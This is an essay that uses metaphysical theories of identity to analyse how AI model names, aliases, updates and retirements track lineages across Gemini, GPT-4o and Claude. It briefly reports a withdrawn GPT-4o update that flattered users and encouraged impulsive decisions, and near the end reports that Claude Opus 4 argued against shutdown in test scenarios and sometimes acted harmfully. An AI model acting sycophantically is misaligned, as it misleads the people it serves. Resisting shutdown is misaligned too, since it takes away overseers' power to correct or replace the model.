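The March preview of 2.5 Pro is a harder case because its name led to two different models at the same time. On the Gemini API, the service in the changelog, a user who requested 03-25 found 05-06 in the response's version field and posted the evidence in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*. Other developers in the thread tested the March name on Vertex AI, using a fixed random seed and setting the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to zero. They compared the text, token counts and token probabilities. The March and May names produced completely different results, while the March name's results were identical to those of gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25, an experimental release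 of the March model.

(That experimental name had caused the opposite complaint. The person who started *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025) liked the newer model and wanted to know why the experimental name still led to the old one.)

A principle in Fine's sense gives one manifestation at each time. "Whatever Google's servers reach under this name" wasn't such a principle that May, because two services were supplying different checkpoints under the name. It is simpler to say that the name referred to the March checkpoint all along, and that only Vertex AI was still supplying it, than to posit two variable embodiments, one for each service.

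A fault in May 2026 gives another reason to distinguish a designation from what the servers do. At about 22:00 UTC on May 29, ten days after the release of Gemini 3.5 Flash, a developer sent 25 short requests to gemini-3.5-flash. Seventeen failed with an error message about a missing model called gemini-v4p1s-rev24-ajax-sentinel. The developer's report, *gemini-3.5-flash alias intermittently returns 404* (2026), suggests that Google was dividing requests among several internal builds and had withdrawn one without removing it from the rotation.

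Google had designated a model, but for about two thirds of these requests the designation failed to take effect. Google called this a fault, which makes sense only if the servers were supposed to be doing something else. If the manifestation of 3.5 Flash were simply whatever the servers supplied, 3.5 Flash would have repeatedly stopped existing and started again that evening.

In the same test, all 12 requests to gemini-flash-latest succeeded, even though Google had announced on May 19 that 3.5 Flash was now the model behind that alias. If the alias had passed requests on to gemini-3.5-flash, and each had failed independently at the same rate as direct requests, the chance of 12 successes would have been about one in a million. So either the alias reached 3.5 Flash by another route, or it still led to an older model.

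Google's choice can also be wrong and still take effect. If Google had pointed gemini-flash-latest at 3.6 Flash a month after releasing 3.8 Flash, it would have broken its own rule, but customers would still have been using 3.6 Flash. Similarly, American courts often uphold the past rulings of a judge whose appointment turns out to have been defective. Google has less freedom with a dated name like gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25. It can send the requests to a checkpoint from May, but it can't make that checkpoint the one from March.

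### A committee that continues by agreement

Designation might also be circular. If Flash continues because Google decides that *Flash* will continue, the explanation seems to assume what it should explain. Fine works through this problem using the example of a university department that has to renew its committees every year.

The circle begins before the first renewal. The department's bylaws also say that forming a committee requires the consent of a majority of the department. Suppose a majority agrees to something of the form ∃x(x is a grievance committee), or "there is an x such that x is a grievance committee". For this to count as consent to the new committee, x must range over committees that include the one they are about to form. The committee's existence therefore depends on an attitude that refers to it indirectly. When the department renews that committee, C, a year later, its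 consent refers to C directly.

Fine argues that describing the consent more modestly doesn't remove the circle. If the department agreed only that certain members would meet regularly to hear grievances, the result would be an informal group. Being a departmental committee is partly a matter of being regarded as one, so the consent has to include the idea of a committee.

On his theory, the circularity affects what C is as well as whether it exists. C is a variable embodiment whose principle determines when it exists, and that principle now involves consent about C, so we can't say what C is without mentioning C.

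Fine compares the two stages with definitions in mathematics. Forming the committee resembles defining the set of natural numbers as the smallest set that contains 0 and, for each number in it, the next number. That definition refers to all sets of that kind, including the one it defines. Letting the committee continue is more like defining a set as the one whose only member is itself. Both definitions might pick out existing sets if sets exist independently of us, but neither works if we construct sets by defining them, because each uses a set we haven't yet built.

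A committee seems to be one of the things we construct, so the comparison looks discouraging. Fine still thinks the circle is harmless, because the department only has to *think* about C. He says that objects in people's thoughts "hide behind a mental barrier" and have only a partial existence there. He suspects that this is enough but doesn't claim to have proved it.

If this works for committees, it should work for lineages, but only for some of what Google does. The server setting that sends gemini-3.5-flash to gemini-3.6-flash pairs one name with another. Because it doesn't involve a thought about Flash, it isn't circular, but it also can't be the sort of consent that keeps a committee in existence. A decision to make another version of Flash is that sort of consent, because the people deciding have Flash in mind.

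It also helps that by then the department can think about C in particular, because C has had a year of members and meetings. Before the first Flash model, Google could only have decided that there should be a product of a certain kind, much as the department did when it formed the committee.

### A history of decisions

Fine's theory still doesn't explain why two successive manifestations belong to one object. Ferrario and colleagues complain that his principle is "like a black box." For organizations, they propose to explain the connection through the history of decisions. An organization in one state is the same as an organization in the next only if a permitted action leads from the first state to the second.

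They illustrate this with the situation calculus, a logical notation for how actions change a system, in which Poss(a, s) means that action a is possible in situation s, and do(a, s) is the resulting situation. Their model organization can only enroll people in roles and remove them. John starts as both a member and the president. The organization enrolls Paul as president, so it briefly has two, and then removes John from the presidency. Its identity depends on its first manifestation, e₀, and the full sequence of its actions, which one can write as ⟨e₀, [a₁, …, aₙ]⟩.

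On this account, an organization can change everything about itself, including its rules for changing rules, as long as it makes each change using a power it has at the time. The account therefore allows for The Inconstants, Fine's society that overhauls its structure every year.

The proposal also leads Ferrario and colleagues to question Fine's condition that variable embodiments are the same exactly when their principles are. Suppose two societies have the same people in the same posts, and on the same day one expels its treasurer while the other accepts its treasurer's resignation. A list of who held which post would be the same for both, though they have done different things. This is a good objection if a principle is just a set of pairs, but a rule could take the decisions into account. One of Ferrario and colleagues' own suggestions is to include an organization's decisions among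 the parts of its manifestation.

A lineage's history would start with the first release and continue through the developer's later decisions. It would exclude /H/, the object that was chat-latest's model on even days and a coffee machine on odd ones, because OpenAI never made the decisions that would produce it. A history of decisions could also follow a lineage through a change of name. Google's main Gemini 4 models have names like Argon and Hydrogen instead of Pro and Flash. When Google released Hydrogen in November for everyday programming, it provided instructions for moving from 3.8 Flash. If Google meant Hydrogen to succeed Flash, a history of decisions could treat it as the next version, but an account based on a shared name couldn't.

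But the history would have to distinguish kinds of decision. The December redirect from 2.5 Pro to 3.8 Flash is also a decision, and if it counted as succession, the Pro lineage would have continued into the Flash lineage. The account also needs limits on what the developer may do, because the test excludes very little if Google may do anything it likes. Making the notice period a condition of success would be too strict. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview would then have failed to succeed Gemini 3 Pro Preview only because the notice was three days short.

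A society also makes its own decisions, through people its statute authorizes, while Flash's history consists only of what Google did with it. The closer parallel is a committee whose department makes all the decisions.

### Sameness as a convention

Glukhov (2026) calls model identity "a convention, not a property" in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. Glukhov argues that neither a model's behavior nor its internal structure determines whether it is the same model as another.

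Behavioral tests can show that two models are different, but they can't prove that two models are the same, because testers can try only finitely many inputs and the models may differ on the next one. In the developers' experiment on Vertex AI, the different results established that the March and May names led to different models there. The identical results from the two March names were strong evidence, though not proof, of a single checkpoint, since matching probabilities would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence.

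Structure has the opposite problem, because many sets of weights can produce the same behavior. A neural network contains layers of simple units, and swapping two units in a layer along with their connections reorders the stored numbers without changing any answer. A layer of only ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders. Other changes, such as rotating the space in which a network represents words, can give infinitely many versions of the same function.

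This argument does not rule out structure as a criterion. Swapping two units changes the weights, so it does make a new checkpoint. Counting every change in the weights as a new checkpoint is too strict for most purposes, but the criterion is definite, and anyone with both files can check it. Glukhov allows a strict or a loose criterion, provided people state which one they are using.

Glukhov considers several replies. An engineer might say that similar behavior, within some tolerance, is enough. Glukhov answers that somebody could alter a model so that it passes every test but still does something harmful in response to one particular input. Glukhov answers the claim that the weights simply are the model by repeating the point about reordered units. A more practical reply is to keep careful records of training, testing and audits, and not to worry about which object results. Glukhov agrees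 that this often works well, but somebody still has to say when two training runs have produced the same system, and when a change is an update rather than a replacement.

Glukhov's argument gives only weak support to the idea that Google can do this by announcing that one model replaces another. If sameness is a convention, developers, regulators and customers can all propose one. The European Union's AI Act requires "identification and traceability" of some AI systems, and Glukhov wants regulators to specify what that identification is based on. A rule that left everything to the developer would also be useless for open-weight models, which have no one in Google's position.

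In May 2025, Google and its customers could agree on which model the name 03-25 pointed to but disagree about whether customers still had the same model, because customers cared whether their prompts and tests still worked. Today Google can decide to send requests for 2.5 Pro to 3.8 Flash and charge the 3.8 Flash price, but customers will have to rerun last year's tests of 2.5 Pro to know whether the results still apply.

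## GPT-4o: updated, replaced, restored and retired

In May 2025 Google's customers mostly complained that their prompts and tests no longer worked. In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model most people had been talking to in ChatGPT, and some users wrote that they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days and stayed in ChatGPT for 641. OpenAI changed it several times during that time. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's release notes, and the checkpoint labels are invented.

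| Date | What OpenAI did | GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| May 13, 2024 | Released GPT-4o | g₁ |
| August 12, 2024 | Updated it, but couldn't specify how the answers differed | g₂ |
| September 3, 2024 | Improved how it used uploaded files | g₃ |
| November 20, 2024 | Improved its writing, for paying users | g₄ |
| January 29, 2025 | Added more recent training data, and more emoji | g₅ |
| March 27, 2025 | Improved how it followed instructions, with fewer emoji | g₆ |
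| April 25, 2025 | Released an update that turned out to flatter people | g₇ |
| April 29, 2025 | Withdrew that update | g₆ |

The table assumes that every update brought new weights. OpenAI later counted five "major" updates before the withdrawal, not six, so it must have considered one of them minor. Outsiders also count differently. For example, Epoch AI, a research group, lists g₅ in its model catalog as a separate model, *GPT-4o (Jan 2025)*.

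Programmers could request three dated snapshots of GPT-4o, from May, August and November 2024. They could also use the alias chatgpt-4o-latest, which, according to OpenAI, "points to the GPT-4o snapshot currently used in ChatGPT." The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the alias risky to build on because it tended to change without warning, and was glad that OpenAI had promised a dated version of the March update. Wu reports that OpenAI never released that version. The checkpoint that most ChatGPT users presumably talked to in the summer of 2025 therefore never had a permanent name.

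### A seat inside a seat

For 451 days, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, the one that answers people who haven't chosen a model. During that time, GPT-4o was also a seat itself, filled by a series of checkpoints.

Fine's theory can describe this as one variable embodiment manifested by another. Let G be the principle that gives the checkpoint serving as GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and let D be the principle for ChatGPT's default model. Then, for April 1, 2025:

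- D(April 1) = /G/, so the default model was GPT-4o.
- G(April 1) = g₆, so GPT-4o was the March checkpoint.

Calling g₆ the default model without mentioning GPT-4o, the middle layer, correctly identifies which weights produced a reply but misdescribes how g₆ became the default. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the default model changed with it. Similarly, the US Constitution has the Chief Justice preside when the Senate tries a president, so when Roberts succeeded Rehnquist, nobody had to appoint him separately to preside at those trials.

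The two descriptions also differ on how long a default model lasted. With the middle layer, ChatGPT kept one default model for 451 days, which Wu calls the longest run of any model since the original ChatGPT. Without it, no default lasted much longer than four months, and the one that lasted longest, g₆, was not the default for a few days in April.

Properties that depend only on the present carry over from g₆ to GPT-4o and to ChatGPT's default model. If g₆ used few emoji on April 1, so did the other two. Age does not carry over. In July 2025, for example, g₆ had been in service for under four months and GPT-4o for fourteen, while ChatGPT had offered a default model since 2022.

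### The update that OpenAI took back

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released g₇ and then withdrew it. Sycophancy here means telling people what they want to hear. Besides flattering users, g₇ validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI thought several changes had together caused this, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Automated test results had looked good, and the few users who tried the update early seemed to like it, though some expert testers had felt something was slightly off.

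OpenAI began releasing g₇ on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had decided that the behavior was unacceptable. Late that night it edited the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started moving everyone back to the previous version, which took about a day.

A former occupant can therefore take its seat again. Fine's conditions allow this, because a function can have the same value at two different times. G's value was g₆ on April 1, g₇ on April 26 and g₆ again on May 1. Human offices work this way too. Grover Cleveland was one person, but historians count him as both the 22nd and the 24th US president because his two terms were not consecutive.

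OpenAI presumably still had a copy of g₆ on its disks that weekend, but g₆ *as* ChatGPT's GPT-4o, a rigid embodiment of the a/P kind, had stopped existing. It existed again on Tuesday, just as the trio of Ana, Ben and Chloe would exist again if their club re-elected them.

But g₆ may not have come back exactly as it left. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers safety testing of the next model, reports that OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt of the version it kept. The old occupant returned if a checkpoint alone fills the seat, but if the system prompt counts as part of the occupant, OpenAI installed a new combination that weekend and another afterward. The difference was probably small, since OpenAI notes that system prompts affect a model's answers less than training does.

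GPT-4o existed continuously that week, because g₇ was GPT-4o while it held the seat. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that "GPT‑4o skewed towards responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous." OpenAI removed g₇ but still attributed its responses to GPT-4o, not to another model using the name.

The changeovers fit Fine's theory less well. For about a day during the switch from g₆ to g₇, and again during the switch back, some people's GPT-4o was g₆ and other people's was g₇. OpenAI also tests each update on a few users before releasing it, so a few people may always have the next GPT-4o already. One could let G take a user as well as a time, but then there would be a separate GPT-4o for everyone who switched at a different moment. It seems better to accept that "which checkpoint is GPT-4o?" sometimes briefly has no single answer, just as a club might have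 no clear chair while it counts the votes.

Each GPT-4o update involves new post-training, the stage in which a developer takes a base model, already trained on a large body of text, and teaches it how to respond to people. If OpenAI starts from the same base model each time, g₆ and g₇ are more like siblings than parent and child.

### GPT-5: one seat filled by a system

On August 7, 2025, GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default, and GPT-4o disappeared from most people's menus. OpenAI's system card describes GPT-5 as a system of several models. A fast model answered most questions, and a slower reasoning model handled harder ones. A router chose between them for each request, based on the type of conversation, the complexity of the question, whether the answer needed tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this." When a user reached a usage limit, a smaller version of each model took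 over.

GPT-5 therefore had at least five seats: the router, the fast model, the reasoning model and the two smaller stand-ins. Their relations to each other were most of what made it a system, as with the chair, secretary and treasurer of a committee. Structuralism has little to work with when a lineage has one seat, but it suits GPT-5 well. (Even GPT-4o had a stand-in for free users who reached their limits, but that model had its own name.)

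OpenAI could also replace one component and leave the rest. On October 3 it updated only GPT-5 Instant, the fast model, to respond better to people in distress. It trained the router continuously on evidence such as how often users switched models. A rigid embodiment of the five components would have stopped existing whenever any of them changed, so GPT-5 is better understood as another variable embodiment. In the notation used for GPT-4o, D now gave the whole GPT-5 system, and successive combinations of components manifested that system.

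The router also solved a problem that Gemini Flash has, which is that its six versions have six exam scores and no rule for combining them. Because the router gave GPT-5 one answer to each question, GPT-5 would have received a single score on an exam, though that score would have depended on which model the router picked for each part. OpenAI reported separate sycophancy scores for the components, where lower is better. The fast model scored 0.052 and the reasoning model 0.040, compared with 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o. Both components did better than GPT-4o, so "GPT-5 is less sycophantic" was true on this test whichever one the router picked.

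It is less clear which model succeeded GPT-4o. The system card lists the fast model as its successor and the reasoning model as the successor to o3, which users previously had to select themselves. A lineage of GPT-4o-like models could therefore continue through the fast model, even though the whole system took over as the default.

By late 2026 this design had largely disappeared from ordinary text chat. OpenAI had planned from the start to combine both abilities in one model. According to the technology news site The Decoder, in March 2026 it moved automatic switching into a "Configure" menu, where users had to turn it on. By June, WinCentral reported, users chose an effort level, with Medium as the default. In August, OpenAI gave paying users a slider and free users a "Think" button for harder questions. With GPT-6 Sol, one model does both jobs and the user decides how long it thinks.

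ChatGPT's voice calls still use something like the old arrangement. Since September, OpenAI has let the voice model use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra to search or to reason about harder questions.

The position of default model appears to have survived all these changes. A single model filled it first, then a system, and then a single model again, but only the occupant's structure changed. Since August 2026, ChatGPT has had separate defaults for free and paying users, which makes it harder to say whether there are now two positions or one position with two occupants.

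### GPT-4o returns, but to a different seat

Within days of the August 2025 launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the protests, and the company restored GPT-4o. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work and had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth."

GPT-5 remained the default when OpenAI restored access to GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several GPT models, appears to be mistaken in reporting that OpenAI restored GPT-4o as the default for paying users. OpenAI's own account mentions only restored access, and Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, describes the returning model as a "legacy option," an older model that people could still select.

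GPT-4o therefore returned to ChatGPT without regaining its seat as the default. Charles Evans Hughes similarly left the Supreme Court as an Associate Justice in 1916 and returned to a different seat in 1930, although his return, as Chief Justice, was a promotion. GPT-4o's return is good evidence for the two layers. The model existed from August 2025 to February 2026 without being the default, so GPT-4o and the default seat can't be the same thing, even though they had shared every checkpoint for 451 days.

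The default seat was never empty, unlike the office of Chief Justice between Rehnquist and Roberts, because GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o immediately. Programmers could still use GPT-4o during the days it was missing. Business and university customers presumably could too, since OpenAI released GPT-5 to them later than to everyone else. If either kind of use counts as a manifestation of GPT-4o, then GPT-4o existed throughout.

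The answer changes if we mean GPT-4o as an ordinary subscriber could get it in ChatGPT, because that did stop existing. On Fine's theory it then began to exist again, as the Chief Justice did when Roberts took office. Ritchie's 2013 account requires a structure's realization to be continuous, which seems to imply that subscribers got a new thing with the same structure. Here Fine's theory fits better with how people talked, since they thanked OpenAI for bringing 4o back.

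After GPT-4o returned, users who selected it didn't always get a reply from it. In late September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, the system might switch to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, whatever the user had selected. Wu describes this as part of the dispute. The other model was a temporary substitute for GPT-4o rather than a new version of it. OpenAI seems to have seen it that way too, since ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

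### A retirement in stages

OpenAI announced on January 29, 2026, that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT two weeks later. One reason it gave was that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could mean about 100,000 people. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026), so most of ChatGPT's users couldn't have chosen it, and the percentage probably understates how many preferred it.

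The February date ended only part of GPT-4o's service:

| What ended | Date |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default | August 7, 2025 |
| GPT-4o as an ordinary option in ChatGPT | February 13, 2026 |
| The alias chatgpt-4o-latest | February 17, 2026 |
| GPT-4o in custom versions of ChatGPT made by business and university customers | April 3, 2026 |
| The May 2024 snapshot | October 23, 2026 |
| The August and November 2024 snapshots | January 14, 2027 (planned) |

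The later dates come from OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, from OpenAI's *Deprecations* and from OpenAI's newer schedule of shutdowns. In early December 2026, then, GPT-4o is still answering programmers' requests. Whether the lineage has ended depends on whether its principle covers only ChatGPT or the programming interface as well. (Anthropic's practice of keeping some retired models in service makes "retired" an even less reliable sign that a model is gone.)

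OpenAI retired the newest GPT-4o checkpoint before the older ones. Once chatgpt-4o-latest closed, programmers could no longer use the version that the protesters had wanted to keep, but they could still use all three snapshots from 2024. Anyone who claims that GPT-4o still exists has to accept that it has reverted to an older version, which would be little comfort to someone who cared about the March 2025 checkpoint.

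OpenAI also named several replacements. It recommended gpt-5.1-chat-latest for chatgpt-4o-latest, then shut that replacement down five months later. It now recommends GPT-6 Luna for the remaining snapshots. Old ChatGPT conversations moved automatically to newer models. When asked whether ChatGPT's voice and image features would still run on GPT-4o, OpenAI said they used a "similar base model" but were ultimately different models.

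### What the protesters wanted to keep

Two studies analyzed posts on X, formerly Twitter, that used the hashtag #keep4o.

| | Lai | Wu |
|---|---|---|
| Period | August 6–14, 2025 | August 1, 2025 – March 31, 2026 |
| Posts | 1,482, in English | 61,846, in 38 languages |
| Accounts | 381 | 6,270 |
| Method | Two researchers coded every post | GPT-4o mini sorted the posts using a researcher's categories |

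Lai found that about 27% of posts expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, such as grief or companionship. About 13% described depending on it for work, and 6% did both. More than half fit none of the study's categories. Wu found explicit reasons for keeping GPT-4o in 22,879 posts. Of these, 37% mentioned trust or a relationship, 31% how GPT-4o responded, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent alternative. A post could count toward two reasons.

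These numbers describe committed protesters, not ChatGPT's users in general. People who didn't mind the change had little reason to use the hashtag, and the accounts in Wu's sample posted almost ten times each on average. Wu's categories also need more checking. One person recoded 200 posts by reason, and their agreement with the majority choice of five AI models ranged from moderate to good. Nobody had yet run the same checks on the study's other categories.

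The protests are compatible with the idea that ChatGPT has one continuing default model. A parish still has a rector after a much-loved one is replaced, though parishioners may grieve and may dislike the new one. If anything, the people complaining often assumed that something had continued. One student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend," which makes sense only if the new model had taken over something that belonged to the old one.

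They do suggest that many of the protesters cared more about the particular model than about the seat it filled. ChatGPT still had a default model after August 7, and OpenAI considered it a better one, but that didn't console them. "Having to use a new @chatgpt model is seriously like meeting a new person," wrote one user whom Lai quotes. Others talked as if ChatGPT were a single thing that had got worse. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about OpenAI's releases, paraphrases a user who found GPT-5 like "a Stepford version of what it used to be."

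But people attached to GPT-4o weren't necessarily attached to one checkpoint. Anyone who had talked to it since its release had already talked to six or seven, perhaps without noticing most of the changes. The protesters may have cared about the inner lineage, GPT-4o, rather than the outer one or any particular set of weights. Or they may have cared about a manner of speaking that survived the updates. Neither study had people choose between these.

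In Wu's data, 42% of the 27,560 posts that made an explicit demand called for access to GPT-4o, and 21% opposed changes in the model's behavior, including the switching of sensitive conversations to other models. People who objected to the switching still had GPT-4o in their menus, so keeping the name was not enough for them. Only about 4% asked for long-term preservation or independent use, for example through fixed snapshots or downloadable weights. One would expect people attached to a checkpoint to request this if they understood how OpenAI's names worked, but many probably didn't understand that.

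Some users were instead attached to companions they had named, such as Rui, Solace and Hugh. One user wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Rui can't simply be GPT-4o, since millions of other people used GPT-4o without ever meeting him. He seems to be a character who depended on the model together with one person's instructions and past conversations. On that user's view, only GPT-4o could fill the model's seat in this arrangement, as Florence and the Machine arguably needs Florence Welch. OpenAI's decision to continue old conversations on newer models implies that other models can fill it too.

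Other complaints were about losing a choice rather than about persistence. In Lai's study, 31 posts described the change in terms such as "forced" or "imposed," and 52% of those also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. The sample is small, and the finding is only an association. The language of grief and attachment was only slightly more common in posts about losing a choice, and that difference could have been due to chance. A menu with both models could satisfy someone who objects to OpenAI deciding alone, whether or not either model belongs to a lasting lineage.

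OpenAI tried to give its newer models the qualities people missed. It said feedback about GPT-4o had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. A good enough successor might eventually have satisfied the 28% whose reasons included the lack of an equivalent alternative. It would not have helped the user in Fortune's report who wrote that every model can say "I love you," but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it."

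## Claude: several model tiers, and a retired model still in use

A few weeks before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3, an older model that also had devoted users, but let its paying customers keep using it. The position Opus 3 retired from is harder to define than GPT-4o's, because Anthropic sells several kinds of Claude at once.

### Four tiers

Anthropic's *Models overview* compares the four models the company recommended in late 2026. Prices are in dollars per million tokens, with input listed before output. The last column counts the versions that programmers could still request in early December, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

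| Tier | Newest version | Recommended for | Price | Versions in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable | 5.2 | Demanding reasoning and long independent tasks | $8 / $40 | 3 |
| Opus | 5.5 | Long programming jobs and office work | $4 / $20 | 6 |
| Sonnet | 5.5 | A balance of speed and intelligence | $2 / $10 | 3 |
| Haiku | 5.5 | Quick, simple work in bulk | from $0.10 / $0.50 | 2 |

According to Anthropic's *Claude models explained*, the tiers differ mainly in how hard a problem each can reliably handle, and at what price and speed. It therefore advises against choosing a tier by subject, such as one for finance and another for science.

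Anthropic also records which tier each model belongs to. A program that requests a model's details gets a field called "line", which is "opus" for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Programmers are supposed to read this field instead of guessing the tier from the model's name.

The top tier is one underlying model sold under two names at the same price. Fable is for the general public, and Mythos is for vetted organizations that do sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* explains that Fable, unlike Mythos, has safety classifiers, which are separate filters that can decline a request. This is a real version of the earlier example in which Anthropic sold one checkpoint as both Claude and Tutor.

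### Are the tiers seats?

Here are the four tiers as a graph:

**Fable → Opus → Sonnet → Haiku**

An arrow means that Anthropic sells this tier for harder problems and at a higher price than the next one. Each tier has had a succession of models and is defined partly by the tiers next to it. Opus 4.1 cost $15 and $75, Opus 5 cost $5 and $25, and Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20. Fable 5.2 is now much cheaper than Opus 4.1 was. Since prices change, the Opus tier is identified by its place between Fable and Sonnet.

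If each tier is a seat, Claude is more like the club's committee than the Chief Justice. Claude would be a variable embodiment whose manifestation has four related parts, each a smaller lineage with its own versions. The single-seat description would fit a tier such as Opus or Haiku, but not Claude as a whole.

One might object that the arrows only compare models. Ranking mountains by height doesn't make the tallest four a single unit, and the same arrow could connect Opus to a cheaper model from OpenAI.

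The tiers also have some working relations. Anthropic describes an arrangement in which a cheaper model does a task and has a more capable one check its plans. On SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 as its adviser came within 10% of Fable 5's score at 63% of the price. But a programmer could presumably use a rival's model as the adviser. A better answer to the objection is that Anthropic assigns each tier its role and price with the others in mind, whereas nobody assigned K2 second place. The relations between the tiers therefore depend on social facts, as Ritchie's 2020 account requires.

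We can test the graph on three kinds of change.

Anthropic's older guide, *Choosing the right Claude model*, lists Haiku, Sonnet and Opus as the three Claude models. In June 2026 Anthropic added Fable as the top tier. The news report *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes the Opus line's future after Fable as uncertain, except as a fallback for the premium models.

Whether the old structure survived depends on what it included. If Opus's seat was by definition the highest, nothing filled it after June, and on Ritchie's strict 2013 account the old group ended. If the structure included only the relations among the three tiers, it continued inside a larger one. The second description seems better, because a company that appoints a chair above its chief executive still has a chief executive, and Anthropic went on to release Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

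Opus 5 was cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks, so the tier that Anthropic sold for harder problems was no longer clearly the more capable one. That doesn't change the arrows, which represent the roles that Anthropic assigns. A lower-tier model can score higher on tests than a higher-tier one for a while.

In 2023 Anthropic sold a main model called Claude and a faster, cheaper one called Claude Instant. It introduced the names Haiku, Sonnet and Opus in 2024. A structuralist can say Haiku took over Instant's seat under a new name.

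Anthropic's list of recommended replacements seems to support this, since it gives Haiku 4.5 as the replacement for Claude Instant. But the list is advice about what to use now, and as with Google's redirects, a recommended replacement isn't necessarily the next occupant of the same seat. The list also gives Haiku 4.5 as the replacement for Claude 1 and Opus 4.8 as the replacement for Claude 2, though Claude 2 succeeded Claude 1. Anthropic retired Claude 1 in November 2024, almost a year before Haiku 4.5 existed, so it must have changed the recommendation since.

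Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 and didn't release another Haiku for a year, during which it released six versions of Opus. It never released a Haiku 5, and in September 2026 its *Claude Fable 5.1* still compared the new model with Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5.

The graph can handle this because each seat can change occupants on its own schedule, just as a club's treasurer can serve for years while its chairs come and go. If we treated a generation, such as "the Claude 5 models", as the structure, the lowest seat would count as empty all summer, even though Haiku 4.5 filled it.

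Claude's lineup therefore gives structuralists more material than chat-latest or Gemini Flash did, but structuralism still doesn't identify one model as *the* current Claude. One Anthropic page recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most work, while another recommends starting with the most intelligent generally available model, which would be Fable.

### Opus 3 after its retirement

Anthropic released Opus 3 in March 2024 and retired it on January 5, 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, all paying users could still choose the model on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, and programmers could apply for access, which the company intended to grant "liberally."

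Under Anthropic's own definition, requests to a retired model fail, but subscribers can still chat with Opus 3 after its retirement. Anthropic acknowledges this inconsistency by calling the model's situation "(partial) retirement."

In January, Opus 3 stopped being one of the models that Anthropic offers as Opus. If it gives a subscriber a poor answer today, nobody would conclude that Opus has got worse. A model can therefore be in service without being any part of its lineage's current manifestation. This matters for Gemini Flash too, because the count of six versions on September 15 assumed that a version belonged if Google was serving it. By that standard, Opus would now have seven current occupants, including Opus 3, which dates from early 2024.

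Anthropic's labels are a better criterion, though not an exact one. Anthropic lists five versions of Opus as active. A sixth, Opus 4.5, is "deprecated", which means it still works but will retire on January 22, 2027. It seems fair to count it until then.

Subscribers can also lose access to a model that has no successor. *Claude Fable 5 is leaving subscriptions, but maybe not for good* (Mangalam, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Anthropic planned to withdraw Fable 5 from its subscriptions after July 7 and restore it when the company had enough computing capacity. Fable had no newer version then, and none was about to succeed it.

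Human office-holders can also stay active after they leave. A retired Supreme Court justice can hear cases on lower federal courts if the Chief Justice assigns them, as Sandra Day O'Connor and David Souter both did. Their votes counted in those courts' decisions but not in the Supreme Court's. A professor emeritus is a closer match for Opus 3, because she may teach the same course as before to fewer students while someone else holds her chair.

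Anthropic also gave Opus 3 a newsletter, *Claude's Corner*, with weekly essays for at least three months. When asked about its preferences, the model had expressed interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works" with the public, and Anthropic suggested a blog. Anthropic's staff review each essay before posting it, but they don't edit the essays and have promised to veto content only rarely. The company doesn't necessarily endorse what Opus 3 writes. Similarly, Pope Benedict XVI continued to live in the Vatican and publish after he resigned in 2013, but his new writing was no longer papal teaching.

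The newsletter is a seat that only one model can fill, since an essay by Opus 5.5 would defeat the purpose. Anthropic named it after Claude, so the company evidently thinks a model can leave the current lineup and still be Claude.

### What Anthropic promised to preserve

Opus 3 was the first model to go through a full retirement under Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on November 4, 2025. Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model about its development and use before retiring it, and to record any preferences it had about future models, but didn't promise to act on them.

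Anthropic gave several reasons for retiring models more gently. Some users value a particular model, and researchers want to study old ones. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 had argued against being shut down and replaced, and when it had no other option, it sometimes resorted to harmful behavior. Anthropic hoped that gentler retirement would give models less reason to resist. The most speculative reason was that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

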